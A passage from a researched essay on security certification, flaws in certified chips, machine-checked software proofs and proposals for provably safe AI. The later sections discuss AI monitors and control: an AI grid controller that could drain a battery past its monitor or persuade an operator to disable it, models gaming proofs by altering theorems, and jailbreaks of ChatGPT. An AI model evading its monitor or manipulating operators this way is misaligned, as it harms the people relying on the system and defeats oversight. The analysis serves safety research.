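This is a good answer to buyers who read the documents, and it answers much of the imprecise criticism. It is a weaker answer to cardholders and passport holders, who never see the documents and did not choose the product. It also does not excuse EUCLEAK, because the leak was within the certificates' scope.

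Defenders of the schemes can also argue that the public sees only the failures. When a laboratory finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it before the product goes on sale, nobody publishes a paper about it. The best figures on flaws caught during testing come from FIPS 140. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports a NIST survey that found security flaws in about half of the cryptographic modules submitted for validation. According to LinuxSecurity's *FIPS Testing Finds Lots Of Mistakes In Crypto IT*, 80 of 164 modules had flaws, which concerned physical security, random number generation or key management. The same survey found security flaws in 88 of 332 implementations of encryption algorithms.

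CMVP, the government programme that validates these modules, later gave a figure of 61% and said vendors had corrected the flaws during testing. It concluded that without the programme, the US government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying a correctly built module.

Even if only a fraction of those flaws were serious, the testing removed far more of them than researchers have ever found in certified products. This is the strongest evidence in favour of certification, but the figures come from the programme itself and do not include the severity of the flaws. CMVP also assumes that nobody else would have found them, but vendors may do less testing of their own when they know that a laboratory will test their product. The most important limit is that the figures do not show how many flaws the laboratories missed.

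There seem to be no comparable figures for the Common Criteria. Patel describes evaluators finding that a device supports only nine of the twelve encryption options listed in its security target. The vendor may then correct the document instead of the product, which makes the certificate accurate but the device no safer. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reports that the US Government Accountability Office criticised the American scheme for offering no evidence that the Common Criteria improved security. The correlation later found between higher assurance levels and milder flaws provides only part of that evidence.

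In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a prominent critic of evaluation, called the scheme sound and saw some benefit in it but did not think it was worth the cost.

The case for secrecy is strongest for chips. An attacker who lacks the source code has to reconstruct it, as Roche did for EUCLEAK, and that delay matters when a manufacturer cannot patch cards already in people's wallets. But secrecy also delays honest researchers, as it did with ROCA, so customers depend more on the few evaluators who are allowed to see the code.

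The case for keeping evaluation reports secret is much weaker. APACS said it knew of no credible evaluation process that published them, but GCHQ told the researchers that reports had to be published for Common Criteria certificates to be recognised abroad. Secrecy about the Ingenico terminal protected the laboratory more than cardholders. According to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals were already using similar attacks on the terminal before the researchers published theirs.

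### What the reforms change

The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, gives vendors duties that continue after certification. BSI lists them in its April 2026 report on an Infineon chip. Infineon must monitor the chip, tell BSI about vulnerabilities found later, and maintain procedures for handling and disclosing them. It must also publish on its website how long it will provide support, how researchers can report flaws, and links to lists of publicly known vulnerabilities. Certification bodies can also suspend or withdraw a certificate if a product no longer meets its requirements.

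These duties address a weakness, since Infineon had made no public statement about EUCLEAK more than six months after its disclosure. Withdrawing a certificate is a less certain remedy, because it does not repair cards already in use and the authority may have to admit that it approved a faulty product. The tachograph dispute suggests that authorities avoid such admissions.

Under EUCC, the vendor still pays for the evaluation. Infineon applied for the certificate and sponsored the evaluation, and its usual laboratory carried it out. The scheme does limit competition among certification bodies at its "high" level, where only national authorities can issue certificates. atsec's *Common Criteria Evaluation* explains that this level begins at AVA_VAN.3. A vendor of secure elements therefore cannot turn to a more lenient private certifier, although it can still choose its laboratory.

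The United States replaced assurance levels with fixed protection profiles, so vendors can no longer leave out inconvenient requirements. The profiles also prescribe the tests, which gives laboratories less room to be lenient and makes it easier for buyers to compare products. This addresses much of the criticism about narrow evaluation boundaries, if the profile covers what matters.

The American approach examines products in less depth. Patel points out that it gives up graded levels of examination and that its vulnerability analysis considers only basic attackers. A laboratory following it would not have to look for a leak like EUCLEAK. Patel advises vendors who face stronger attackers to pay for separate penetration testing. Both approaches remain in use. Of the 13 evaluations that atsec, a testing laboratory, lists for 2026, nine used protection profiles without an assurance level and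 four had an EAL.

Some researchers would rather change the incentives. Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay anyone who finds a flaw in a certified product on which the public has to rely. The reward would be $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4, so certification bodies would lose money when laboratories were careless. The larger reward would easily have covered the cost of Roche's equipment, though perhaps not two years of work. The duties that BSI lists under EUCC include no such reward. Anderson and Fuloria suggest giving buyers control where they are powerful enough to use it. For example, companies that run power stations or refineries bear the losses from an attack and can demand the tests they want from their suppliers.

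No reform can make evaluators test for attacks that nobody has invented, and AI is now helping to find new ones. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, neither of which affected products in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI stated jointly that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that these weaknesses prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency a few days earlier. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. They have not named the algorithms or published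 their methods, so outsiders cannot yet link the weaknesses to any certified product. If certified chips use the affected algorithms, an evaluator could have checked the code perfectly and still approved a chip that attackers can now break.

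## How formally verified software has fared under testing

Common Criteria evaluators read documents, inspect code and run tests, but even EAL7 does not require proofs about the product's code. Some developers write such proofs anyway, outside certification, and use software to check every step. Researchers have thoroughly tested several programs verified this way and found almost no errors in the parts the proofs covered, but many in the surrounding code and tools.

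### What a machine-checked proof covers

The developer first writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program should do. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the specification might be that the result is at least as large as each input. The developer, or now often an AI system, then writes a proof, a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, the proof covers all inputs.

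The specification may still be too weak. A function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would satisfy the specification above, which doesn't require the result to be one of the two inputs. The proof also rests on assumptions about everything the code depends on, such as the operating system, the network and the processor. The tools that check the proof and turn the code into a running program may also be faulty.

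### Random programs against a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one can make a correct program behave incorrectly. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it along with ten other compilers, five of them commercial, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

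The team wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was almost certainly wrong. The hard part was generating programs with only one correct result, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 others up to the compiler.

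"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports more than 325 bugs found over three years, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning.

At first, testing found errors in CompCert too. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled program returned false because CompCert compared the two as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This error and five similar ones were in the front end, the stage that reads the source code. The proof did not cover that stage. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. It omitted the fact that one field of an instruction holds only 16 bits, so CompCert put numbers there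 that did not fit, and the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected them.

Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, but they found some in the optimisation stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to parts of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith's tests had found no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing, whereas the commercial compilers had failed within hours.

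Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so the result does not cover them. For the rest of the language, the result is strong evidence, because the same kind of test found bugs in all ten other compilers.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems

A compiler is a favourable case for proofs because it only reads and writes files. A distributed system is a harder case, because its servers must agree on their data even when the network loses messages or a server crashes while saving a file. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes of such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, fed the systems duplicated messages and disk errors, and spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the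 protocols the servers follow to reach agreement.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deletes its old backup before it has saved the new one |
| Specification | 2 | A check that can never fail |
| Proof tools | 3 | The tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, and the other two made them return wrong results. One of the nine was also a security flaw. Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check whether a user's data contained them, so a client could hide a second command inside the first.

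One of the crashes happened in proved code. Verdi listed the entries that another server had missed by running a function that called itself once per entry. When the other server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the memory reserved for such calls. The developers had proved that the function returns the right list, but not that it can do so in the available memory. Fonseca and colleagues group this bug with those in the connecting code because the limit came from the program's runtime environment.

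IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, although the program did so. The researchers disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed the proof check. Such a program could charge a customer again if the same payment request arrived twice.

The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup, but the build tool read only the first line of the result, which reported no errors.

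The developers confirmed all the problems the researchers reported. IronFleet's developers did not consider the missing requirement a bug, because their definition of the guarantee did not include it, but they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports on four unverified systems and found protocol errors in all four, which makes the absence of such errors in the verified systems impressive. But protocol errors made up only 12 of the 555 reported bugs, about 2%, while storage and management tools accounted for 390. A proof limited to the protocol would have left nearly all of the reported bugs in place.

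In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that formal verification should be compared with other methods given the same resources. He is right that the study can't show whether proofs are the best use of a developer's time. A team that put the same effort into testing might also have produced bug-free protocols. His objection does not affect the finding about where the bugs were.

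### Flaws reported in 2025 and 2026

AI systems now write many of the proofs and also search verified programs for flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test of lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof language Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

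On its own, this theorem is weaker than it sounds. A program that left the data unchanged when compressing and decompressing would satisfy it. The theorem also does not cover files that the program did not compress itself, which are the ones an attacker would send. lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format.

The tester removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip before an AI agent searched it for bugs, so that signs of verification would not lead the agent to give up. The agent used 16 fuzzers, programs that run software repeatedly on altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

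The agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserved only 23. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed its contents as that large could make the program write past the end of its memory. The agent also crashed lean-zip through its ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A fix for the runtime was pending when the tester updated the article.

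In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a cryptographic library that the company Cryspen promotes as formally verified, computed wrong results on some ARM processors. The error was in fallback code that the library used on processors without a certain instruction. Cryspen had not verified this code, and corrected it after the report.

Announcements can make the verified part of a system sound larger than it is. In October 2025, two companies said they would verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that lets one computer prove to others that it ran a program correctly. After a bug became known, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties for certain parts of the system. Customers need more than the label "formally verified" or "EAL6+" to know what the label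 covers.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

The programs above came with proofs because their developers planned for them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries that other people had written without planning for proofs. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

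The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with fuzzers. Each test is a small program that passes an input to a library. The team turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the AI model Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB. The checker in the proof tool Rocq confirmed the proofs.

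*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or roughly 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and corrected hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the corrected version.

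The work took a few weeks, which Anthropic compares with the 20 person-years it took to verify the operating system kernel seL4. But the seL4 proof establishes what the kernel does, while most of these proofs establish only that a program does not crash, so a library that calculated every result wrongly could pass. In at least one case, the team also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

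The size limit on inputs is generous for most purposes, and other conditions matter more in practice. A function has no proof unless a test calls it. The proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most computers have x86 or ARM processors, which need different machine code.

A proof about machine code applies to the instructions that the processor will execute, so a compiler bug like those Yang and colleagues found cannot invalidate it. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. x86 is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V but much more widely used.

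Proofs against memory errors would prevent many flaws in certified products. Buffer overflows alone made up 29% of the flaws that Janovsky and colleagues matched to Common Criteria certificates. But the faulty code behind ROCA and EUCLEAK could have passed such a proof, because neither flaw was a memory error.

### What the seL4 proofs leave out about time

seL4 is a small kernel that keeps the programs on a computer apart. Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code does what the specification requires. Yang and colleagues warned two years later that a faulty compiler could undermine such a proof, and the seL4 team has since extended the proof to the machine code for some processors. In 2013 the team also proved that one program cannot learn another's data through the kernel's memory and functions unless the system's configuration allows it.

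That proof excludes timing. Its model contains the values in memory and registers after each step, but not how long the step took or which data the processor had kept in its cache. The theorem therefore remains true even on a computer where one program uses the Spectre flaw to read another's secrets. seL4's developers acknowledge that the proofs don't cover timing channels.

Researchers have worked on closing the gap by giving each compartment its own part of the cache and clearing what remains whenever the processor switches between compartments. To prove that this works, they need to know every place where the processor keeps traces of earlier work, but processor manuals don't list them all. The processor must also provide a way to clear those traces. The solution therefore depends partly on the manufacturer, not just on the kernel.

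### A proof for the ROCA key generator

A machine-checked proof of Infineon's key generator would not have exposed the ROCA flaw if it had used the obvious specification, the textbook definition of an RSA key. That definition requires p and q to be primes of the right length, N to be their product, and the private exponent to match the public one. The flawed generator met all of these requirements, and its keys encrypted and signed correctly.

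Each ROCA key is acceptable on its own, and the flaw shows only in the range of keys that the generator can produce. In the miniature version with M = 210, only 12 of the 48 permitted remainders occur. For real 512-bit keys, the generator could produce about 2^62 of some 2^216 permitted remainders. A specification has to cover this range, for instance by limiting how likely any single prime may be.

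The choice of limit matters because even a reasonable one could allow breakable keys. Someone might require 256 bits of randomness in each prime, far more than anybody could search. The generator would have failed that requirement for 512-bit keys, whose primes had 99 bits of randomness, but passed it for 2,048-bit keys, whose primes had about 309 bits but which the ROCA attack could still break.

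A better requirement is that no prime may be more than twice as likely as it would be in an even choice among all primes of that length. An attack could then succeed at most four times as often against these keys as against ideal ones, a factor of two for each of the two primes. An even choice among 1,024-bit primes gives more than 1,000 bits of randomness, so Infineon's generator would have missed this requirement by about 700 bits. No proof could have shown that the generator met it, because p depends only on k and a, which have too few combinations.

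Such a requirement takes one line to write, but the proof also needs an assumption about the chip's source of random numbers, usually that all bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the faulty Taiwanese identity cards, the source sometimes produced only zeros, so a correct proof based on that assumption would not have made the keys secure.

The difficulty of the proof depends on how the generator picks its next number after a failure. If it draws a new random number each time, every prime in the range is equally likely, and the argument is short. To be fast enough for a smart card, a generator may instead count upwards from a random starting point. Primes that follow a long gap then come up more often, so the proof has to deal with how unevenly primes are spaced.

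A simple test can reveal a missing requirement. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof still passes. IronFleet's proof still passed when the tool disabled its handling of repeated requests. An evaluator could similarly replace a key generator with one that always returns the same two primes. If the proof still passes, the specification does not require the primes to be random.

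### A proof for the EUCLEAK code

Developers can try to prove that a program's running time does not depend on the secrets it handles. In practice, this means no secret may affect which instructions the program executes, which memory addresses it uses, or the inputs of any instruction that takes longer for some numbers than for others.

Infineon's inversion code could not have met this requirement. The number of divisions in its Euclidean algorithm depended on k, so the statement to be proved was false.

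Infineon could have replied that the mask makes the variation harmless because the algorithm works on m·k, not k. Stated as a theorem, the claim is that each pattern of timings has the same probability for every value of k. As a small example of a mask that is too short, suppose m can only be 1, 2 or 3, and the chip takes remainders modulo 23.

| Secret k | Possible masked values | Divisions needed |
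|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 10, 15 | 4, 3, 4 |
| 11 | 11, 22, 10 | 2, 2, 3 |

An attacker who counts four divisions knows that k was not 11. But if m can be any number from 1 to 22, multiplying by k only reorders those 22 numbers, so the masked value is equally likely to be any of them, whatever k is, and the theorem holds. An attempt to prove this would have failed for Infineon's 32-bit mask but could have succeeded for a mask drawn from the full range. Infineon eventually corrected the problem by making the mask as long as k.

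The same approach would have exposed Minerva and TPM-Fail, where the time a multiplication took depended on the secret. It would have missed the leak in Google's Titan token, whose chip multiplied in constant time but revealed the secret through its emissions. A proof that ruled out such a leak would need a description of what the chip emits as it handles different values, and someone would have to check that description against measurements of a real chip.

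### What it costs to state and prove each property

| Property | What someone must write down | Difficulty of the proof | Flaws it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes or memory errors | Little, if tests already exist | Low for AI systems by late 2026 | Neither ROCA nor EUCLEAK |
| Key generator returns valid RSA keys | The textbook definition | Moderate | Neither ROCA nor EUCLEAK |
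| Primes chosen almost evenly | A limit, and a model of the random source | Low for simple designs, high for fast ones | ROCA |
| Timing independent of secrets | Which values are secret, and how long each instruction takes | Low for code written with this in mind | EUCLEAK, Minerva, TPM-Fail |
| No leak through emissions | A physical model of the chip | High | Titan, if the model is accurate |

The entries on difficulty are rough judgements, but some published figures on cost and time are available for comparison. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that proved the correctness of a library used in the messaging app Signal in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. That cost does not include the descriptions of what each public function should do, or the library of mathematical facts that the system assumes without proof. Category's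 *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that in July 2025 it took four person-weeks to prove, for a model of a transaction system, the single property that every accepted transaction can pay its fees.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs take less effort, the difficult work shifts to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but ROCA is evidence for it. A proof that the keys were valid would not have helped, however easy it was to produce. The missing requirement was short, but someone had to realise it was needed.

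### Which failures proofs would prevent

Machine-checked proofs are most useful against weaknesses in evaluation. A proof checker applies the same rules to every step, and its result doesn't depend on who pays for the check. An evaluator may notice a variable running time, spend three weeks failing to exploit it and move on, but a proof attempt stays incomplete until someone changes the code or the claim. This could have prevented EUCLEAK, provided the evaluation included the timing requirement.

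People still have to check what the theorem states and whether the tools ran properly. Axiom, a company that uses AI agents to write Lean proofs, has people review its specifications and the translation of the code into Lean. It also checks automatically that the agents have not altered the theorem they were supposed to prove. An evaluator can inspect these parts much faster than an entire cryptographic library, but one overlooked mistake in them can invalidate every proof, as IronFleet's build tool showed.

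Proofs do not close specification gaps. Writing a requirement in mathematical notation can reveal that it is vague, but a precise requirement can still be the wrong one. Proofs could even prolong these gaps if people stop looking for other problems. The managers of the Hong Kong signalling project placed unfounded trust in core software because it had a safety certificate, and a machine-checked proof would probably inspire even more trust.

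Assurance may cover less if chip makers replace laboratory tests with proofs. A proof about a chip's software relies on a description of the processor, the random source and the attacker's measurements, and the guarantee excludes whatever that description omits. A laboratory that tests a finished chip works with the real processor and its real emissions, so it can discover by chance effects that nobody has described.

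Combining verification with testing need not take much effort. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests aimed only at the specifications, the proof tools and the connecting code, which was typically a few hundred lines long. These tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

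## What the record implies for verified guarantees about AI

Some AI researchers want to use machine-checked proofs for something much harder than verifying a compiler or a key generator. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above a certain level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of an AI system's safety. It argues that testing cannot provide one, because testers can miss a serious flaw. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though evaluators had examined it for months.

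### World model, specification and verifier

The approach called "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it can't be exact, it should err on the side of caution if possible.

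Each component has a rough counterpart in Common Criteria.

| Component | Counterpart in certification | Result if it is deficient |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions about the product's surroundings | The proof does not apply to the real situation (scope limit) |
| Safety specification | Written security requirements | The system does harm that the rules allow (specification gap) |
| Verifier | Evaluation laboratory | A system that breaks the rules gets approval (evaluation weakness) |

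Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from black-box simulators to cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited, and even to descriptions proved consistent with the laws of physics. Only the top three of the eleven levels for verifiers give the strong guarantees they want, and ordinary testing is near the bottom.

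The guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts every four seconds takes about 7.9 million steps a year. The formula guarantees only a 0.04% chance of a safe year if ε is one in a million, and a 99.2% chance if ε is one in a billion. The true chance may be much higher, because an error in the model does not always lead to harm. But someone has to justify the value of ε, and confirming one in a billion from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would require a single controller to run for about 380 years without an error in the model.

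*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware run only programs that come with a proof that they follow the rules. A DNA synthesis machine, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker, and people would keep control of the specifications. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found a proof, because the checker would verify it, and one existing checker has only 300 lines of code.

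Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. AI would write the code from what a network has learned. They call this approach the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality, because a hostile AI could find and exploit any weakness that a proof has not ruled out. That is a good reason to want proofs, but a real chip can also fail in ways that its mathematical description omits, such as by leaking a key through its emissions.

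### ARIA's change of direction

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple led at first. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA originally wanted to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical uses, and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on this less likely than before.

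ARIA has since dropped two parts of the plan. It moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building proof tools. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that it did this because it expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. It also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, according to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The nine teams from the first round can finish their projects, which University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes as work on quantitative guarantees for AI systems. ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware secure.

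ARIA's programme now concentrates on using AI to produce guarantees about other software, rather than on guaranteeing what an AI system will do. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the open release of high-risk AI, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics failed. But the original idea will get less practical testing before the programme ends in late 2027.

### The argument from past failures

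The history of certification suggests an argument against guaranteed safe AI:

1. Security chips, flight computers and railway signalling have narrow, fixed functions, and engineers have had decades to learn how to specify and check them.
2. Some of these products still failed seriously, often in a situation or a property that the specification had left out.
3. General AI has far more such situations and properties, because it handles open-ended requests and acts through people and other software.
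4. Guarantees about general AI will therefore have omissions too, and some of these will be serious.

Biology illustrates the third step. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it could do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since researchers don't yet know what much of our genetic material does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Cars are far easier to model than bodies, but no manufacturer can prove that its self-driving vehicles will not crash, even though such a proof would be very valuable.

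Verified guarantees about AI are likely to have omissions, but they can still be useful. The Airbus flight control software had a serious omission and caused one such accident in 28 million flight hours. That record would also be excellent for an AI system if nobody were trying to make it fail. If there are attackers, or the AI itself might be hostile, the security chips are a better comparison, and one omission may be enough to make the system fail.

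Another objection comes from Alfonseca and colleagues, who used computability theory to argue that it is impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. This does not refute safe AI design in general, although *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, notes that many popular summaries present it that way. No single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but a developer needs a proof for only one program and can refuse to run any program without one. The same limits apply to operating systems, and they did not prevent the proofs for seL4.

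### The case for proofs despite the record

Supporters can reply that most of the failed certificates were not proofs of the property that failed. Attempts to prove the right properties would have exposed both ROCA and EUCLEAK, and the parts of verified software covered by proofs have held up well under testing. Ammann cites a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. The certification record is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on expert inspection than against relying on proofs.

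Anyone who has a program, its specification and the proof can also run the checker themselves, whereas outsiders can't repeat the confidential evaluation of a security chip. AI companies may object that sharing these would reveal trade secrets. Ammann suggests that a cryptographic method called zero-knowledge proofs could help, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but she says the method needs more work before it suits this purpose.

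The effort of verification is less of an obstacle than it was. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that the two really hard steps were generating code that meets a specification and proving that it does. By October 2026, AI could do much of this work for existing software libraries within weeks. The talk's speaker welcomes verified tools but thinks that building them instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. Easier proofs only partly answer this objection, because a developer who releases only what has been proven must still leave out every ability that nobody can specify.

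Past failures also show that the effort AI saves should go into specifications and assumptions. Certification laboratories had to divide their time between these and thousands of lines of code. Ammann's programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as a reason for hope. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of the theory reduced failures to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but engineers could also study the collapsed bridges, while a guarantee against an AI catastrophe has to work without a long series of catastrophes to learn from.

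They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI could not reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans without one. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every way in, while an attacker needs to understand only one, as Roche did when he studied a single algorithm on Infineon's chips. They argue more convincingly that all approaches to safety depend on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires people to write them down.

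### A proved controller for a power grid

Ammann describes a design in which an AI controls a physical system while a monitor watches it and a simpler backup controller stands by. Engineers then prove that the combination is safe. Suppose an AI runs a large battery that helps keep a power grid at 50 hertz, and the grid is safe as long as the frequency stays within 500 millihertz of that value. Let x be the current deviation in millihertz. Over the next second the battery changes it by u, and everything else on the grid changes it by w:

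x′ = x + u + w

The world model assumes that w is always between −50 and 50. The AI proposes a value of u each second, and the monitor accepts it only if x + u is between −450 and 450. Otherwise the backup controller moves the frequency 100 millihertz closer to 50 hertz, or to exactly 50 hertz if it is less than 100 millihertz away.

If the deviation is 400 and the AI proposes to add 80, the monitor rejects the proposal because the result would be 480. The backup then reduces the deviation to 300, and other influences on the grid put the next value between 250 and 350.

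The proof takes a few lines. An accepted proposal leaves a deviation of at most 450, and the backup leaves at most 400. Other influences add at most 50, so a grid that starts within the safe range stays there. This holds whatever the AI proposes, even if the AI is hostile, and the proof doesn't require anyone to understand its neural network.

### What the guarantee would leave out

This proof does not account for batteries running empty, which is easy to overlook. The AI could keep making proposals that the monitor accepts until the battery has no charge left, and the backup would then have no power to raise the frequency the next time it fell. The proof is still correct for its world model, which does not include the battery's charge. Engineers could easily add the charge to the model once somebody noticed it was missing.

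The assumed limit of 50 could also be exceeded. If a large power station fails and the frequency drops by 150 millihertz in one second, a deviation of −400 becomes −550. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitors that check during operation whether the model's assumptions still hold, and backup systems that rely on weaker assumptions. Such a monitor could detect a battery slowly running down if its designers had included the battery's charge among the things it checks. It would help less with a sudden power loss, because the grid would leave the safe range in the same second that the assumption failed.

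Other omissions concern the equipment and the people around it. A frequency sensor could get stuck reading 50 hertz, or the AI could persuade an operator to switch the monitor off. Engineers can list most of these dangers for a battery, but the list is much longer for an AI system that writes software and talks to millions of people. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release. A guarantee for the released product would not cover that period.

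The failures of certified chips are direct evidence about Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, as well as an analogy, because their plan needs tamper-resistant hardware that checks proofs and signatures and refuses unapproved programs. The YubiKey's chip was tamper-resistant hardware certified at EAL6+, and Roche extracted a key from it. If a machine accepts any program signed with a certain key, someone who extracts that key can sign an unsafe program. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise that the security of their system depends on this hardware, and they call for proofs that it detects every physically possible attack, a standard far beyond what today's certificates establish.

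### AI models that change after certification

Common Criteria has no established way to evaluate AI components. Evaluators normally test each item on a list, such as the encryption options a device claims to support. Patel points out that a machine-learning component has no such list, because its behaviour is a learned function. Its typical failures, such as errors on inputs that are designed to fool it or that differ from its training data, are not known in advance. It is unclear what a security requirement for an image classifier should state or how a laboratory would test it. Retraining the model also produces a new version that the certificate does not cover.

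For software that changes constantly, Patel considers certifying either the process that produces each version or a small, stable core, while the rest is free to change. No certification scheme has a workable version of either yet. The grid controller has such a core. Its proof holds for every proposal the AI could make, so the operator can retrain or replace the AI without redoing the proof, as long as the monitor, the backup and the assumptions stay the same.

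A new model can still expose an old omission. If the first AI never had a reason to empty the battery, the grid could run safely for years. A more capable successor might discover that selling the last of the charge is profitable. The proof would be as valid as before, but the operating record would no longer be a good guide to the grid's safety.

When a neural network controls a system directly, a proof has to cover the network itself. Ammann's programme is working on "neural certificates" for this purpose. An AI searches for a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, for example a number that must fall with each step until the system is stable. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. The operator would have to repeat the check after each retraining, which is more realistic than repeating an evaluation that takes months.

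### Who writes down "harm"

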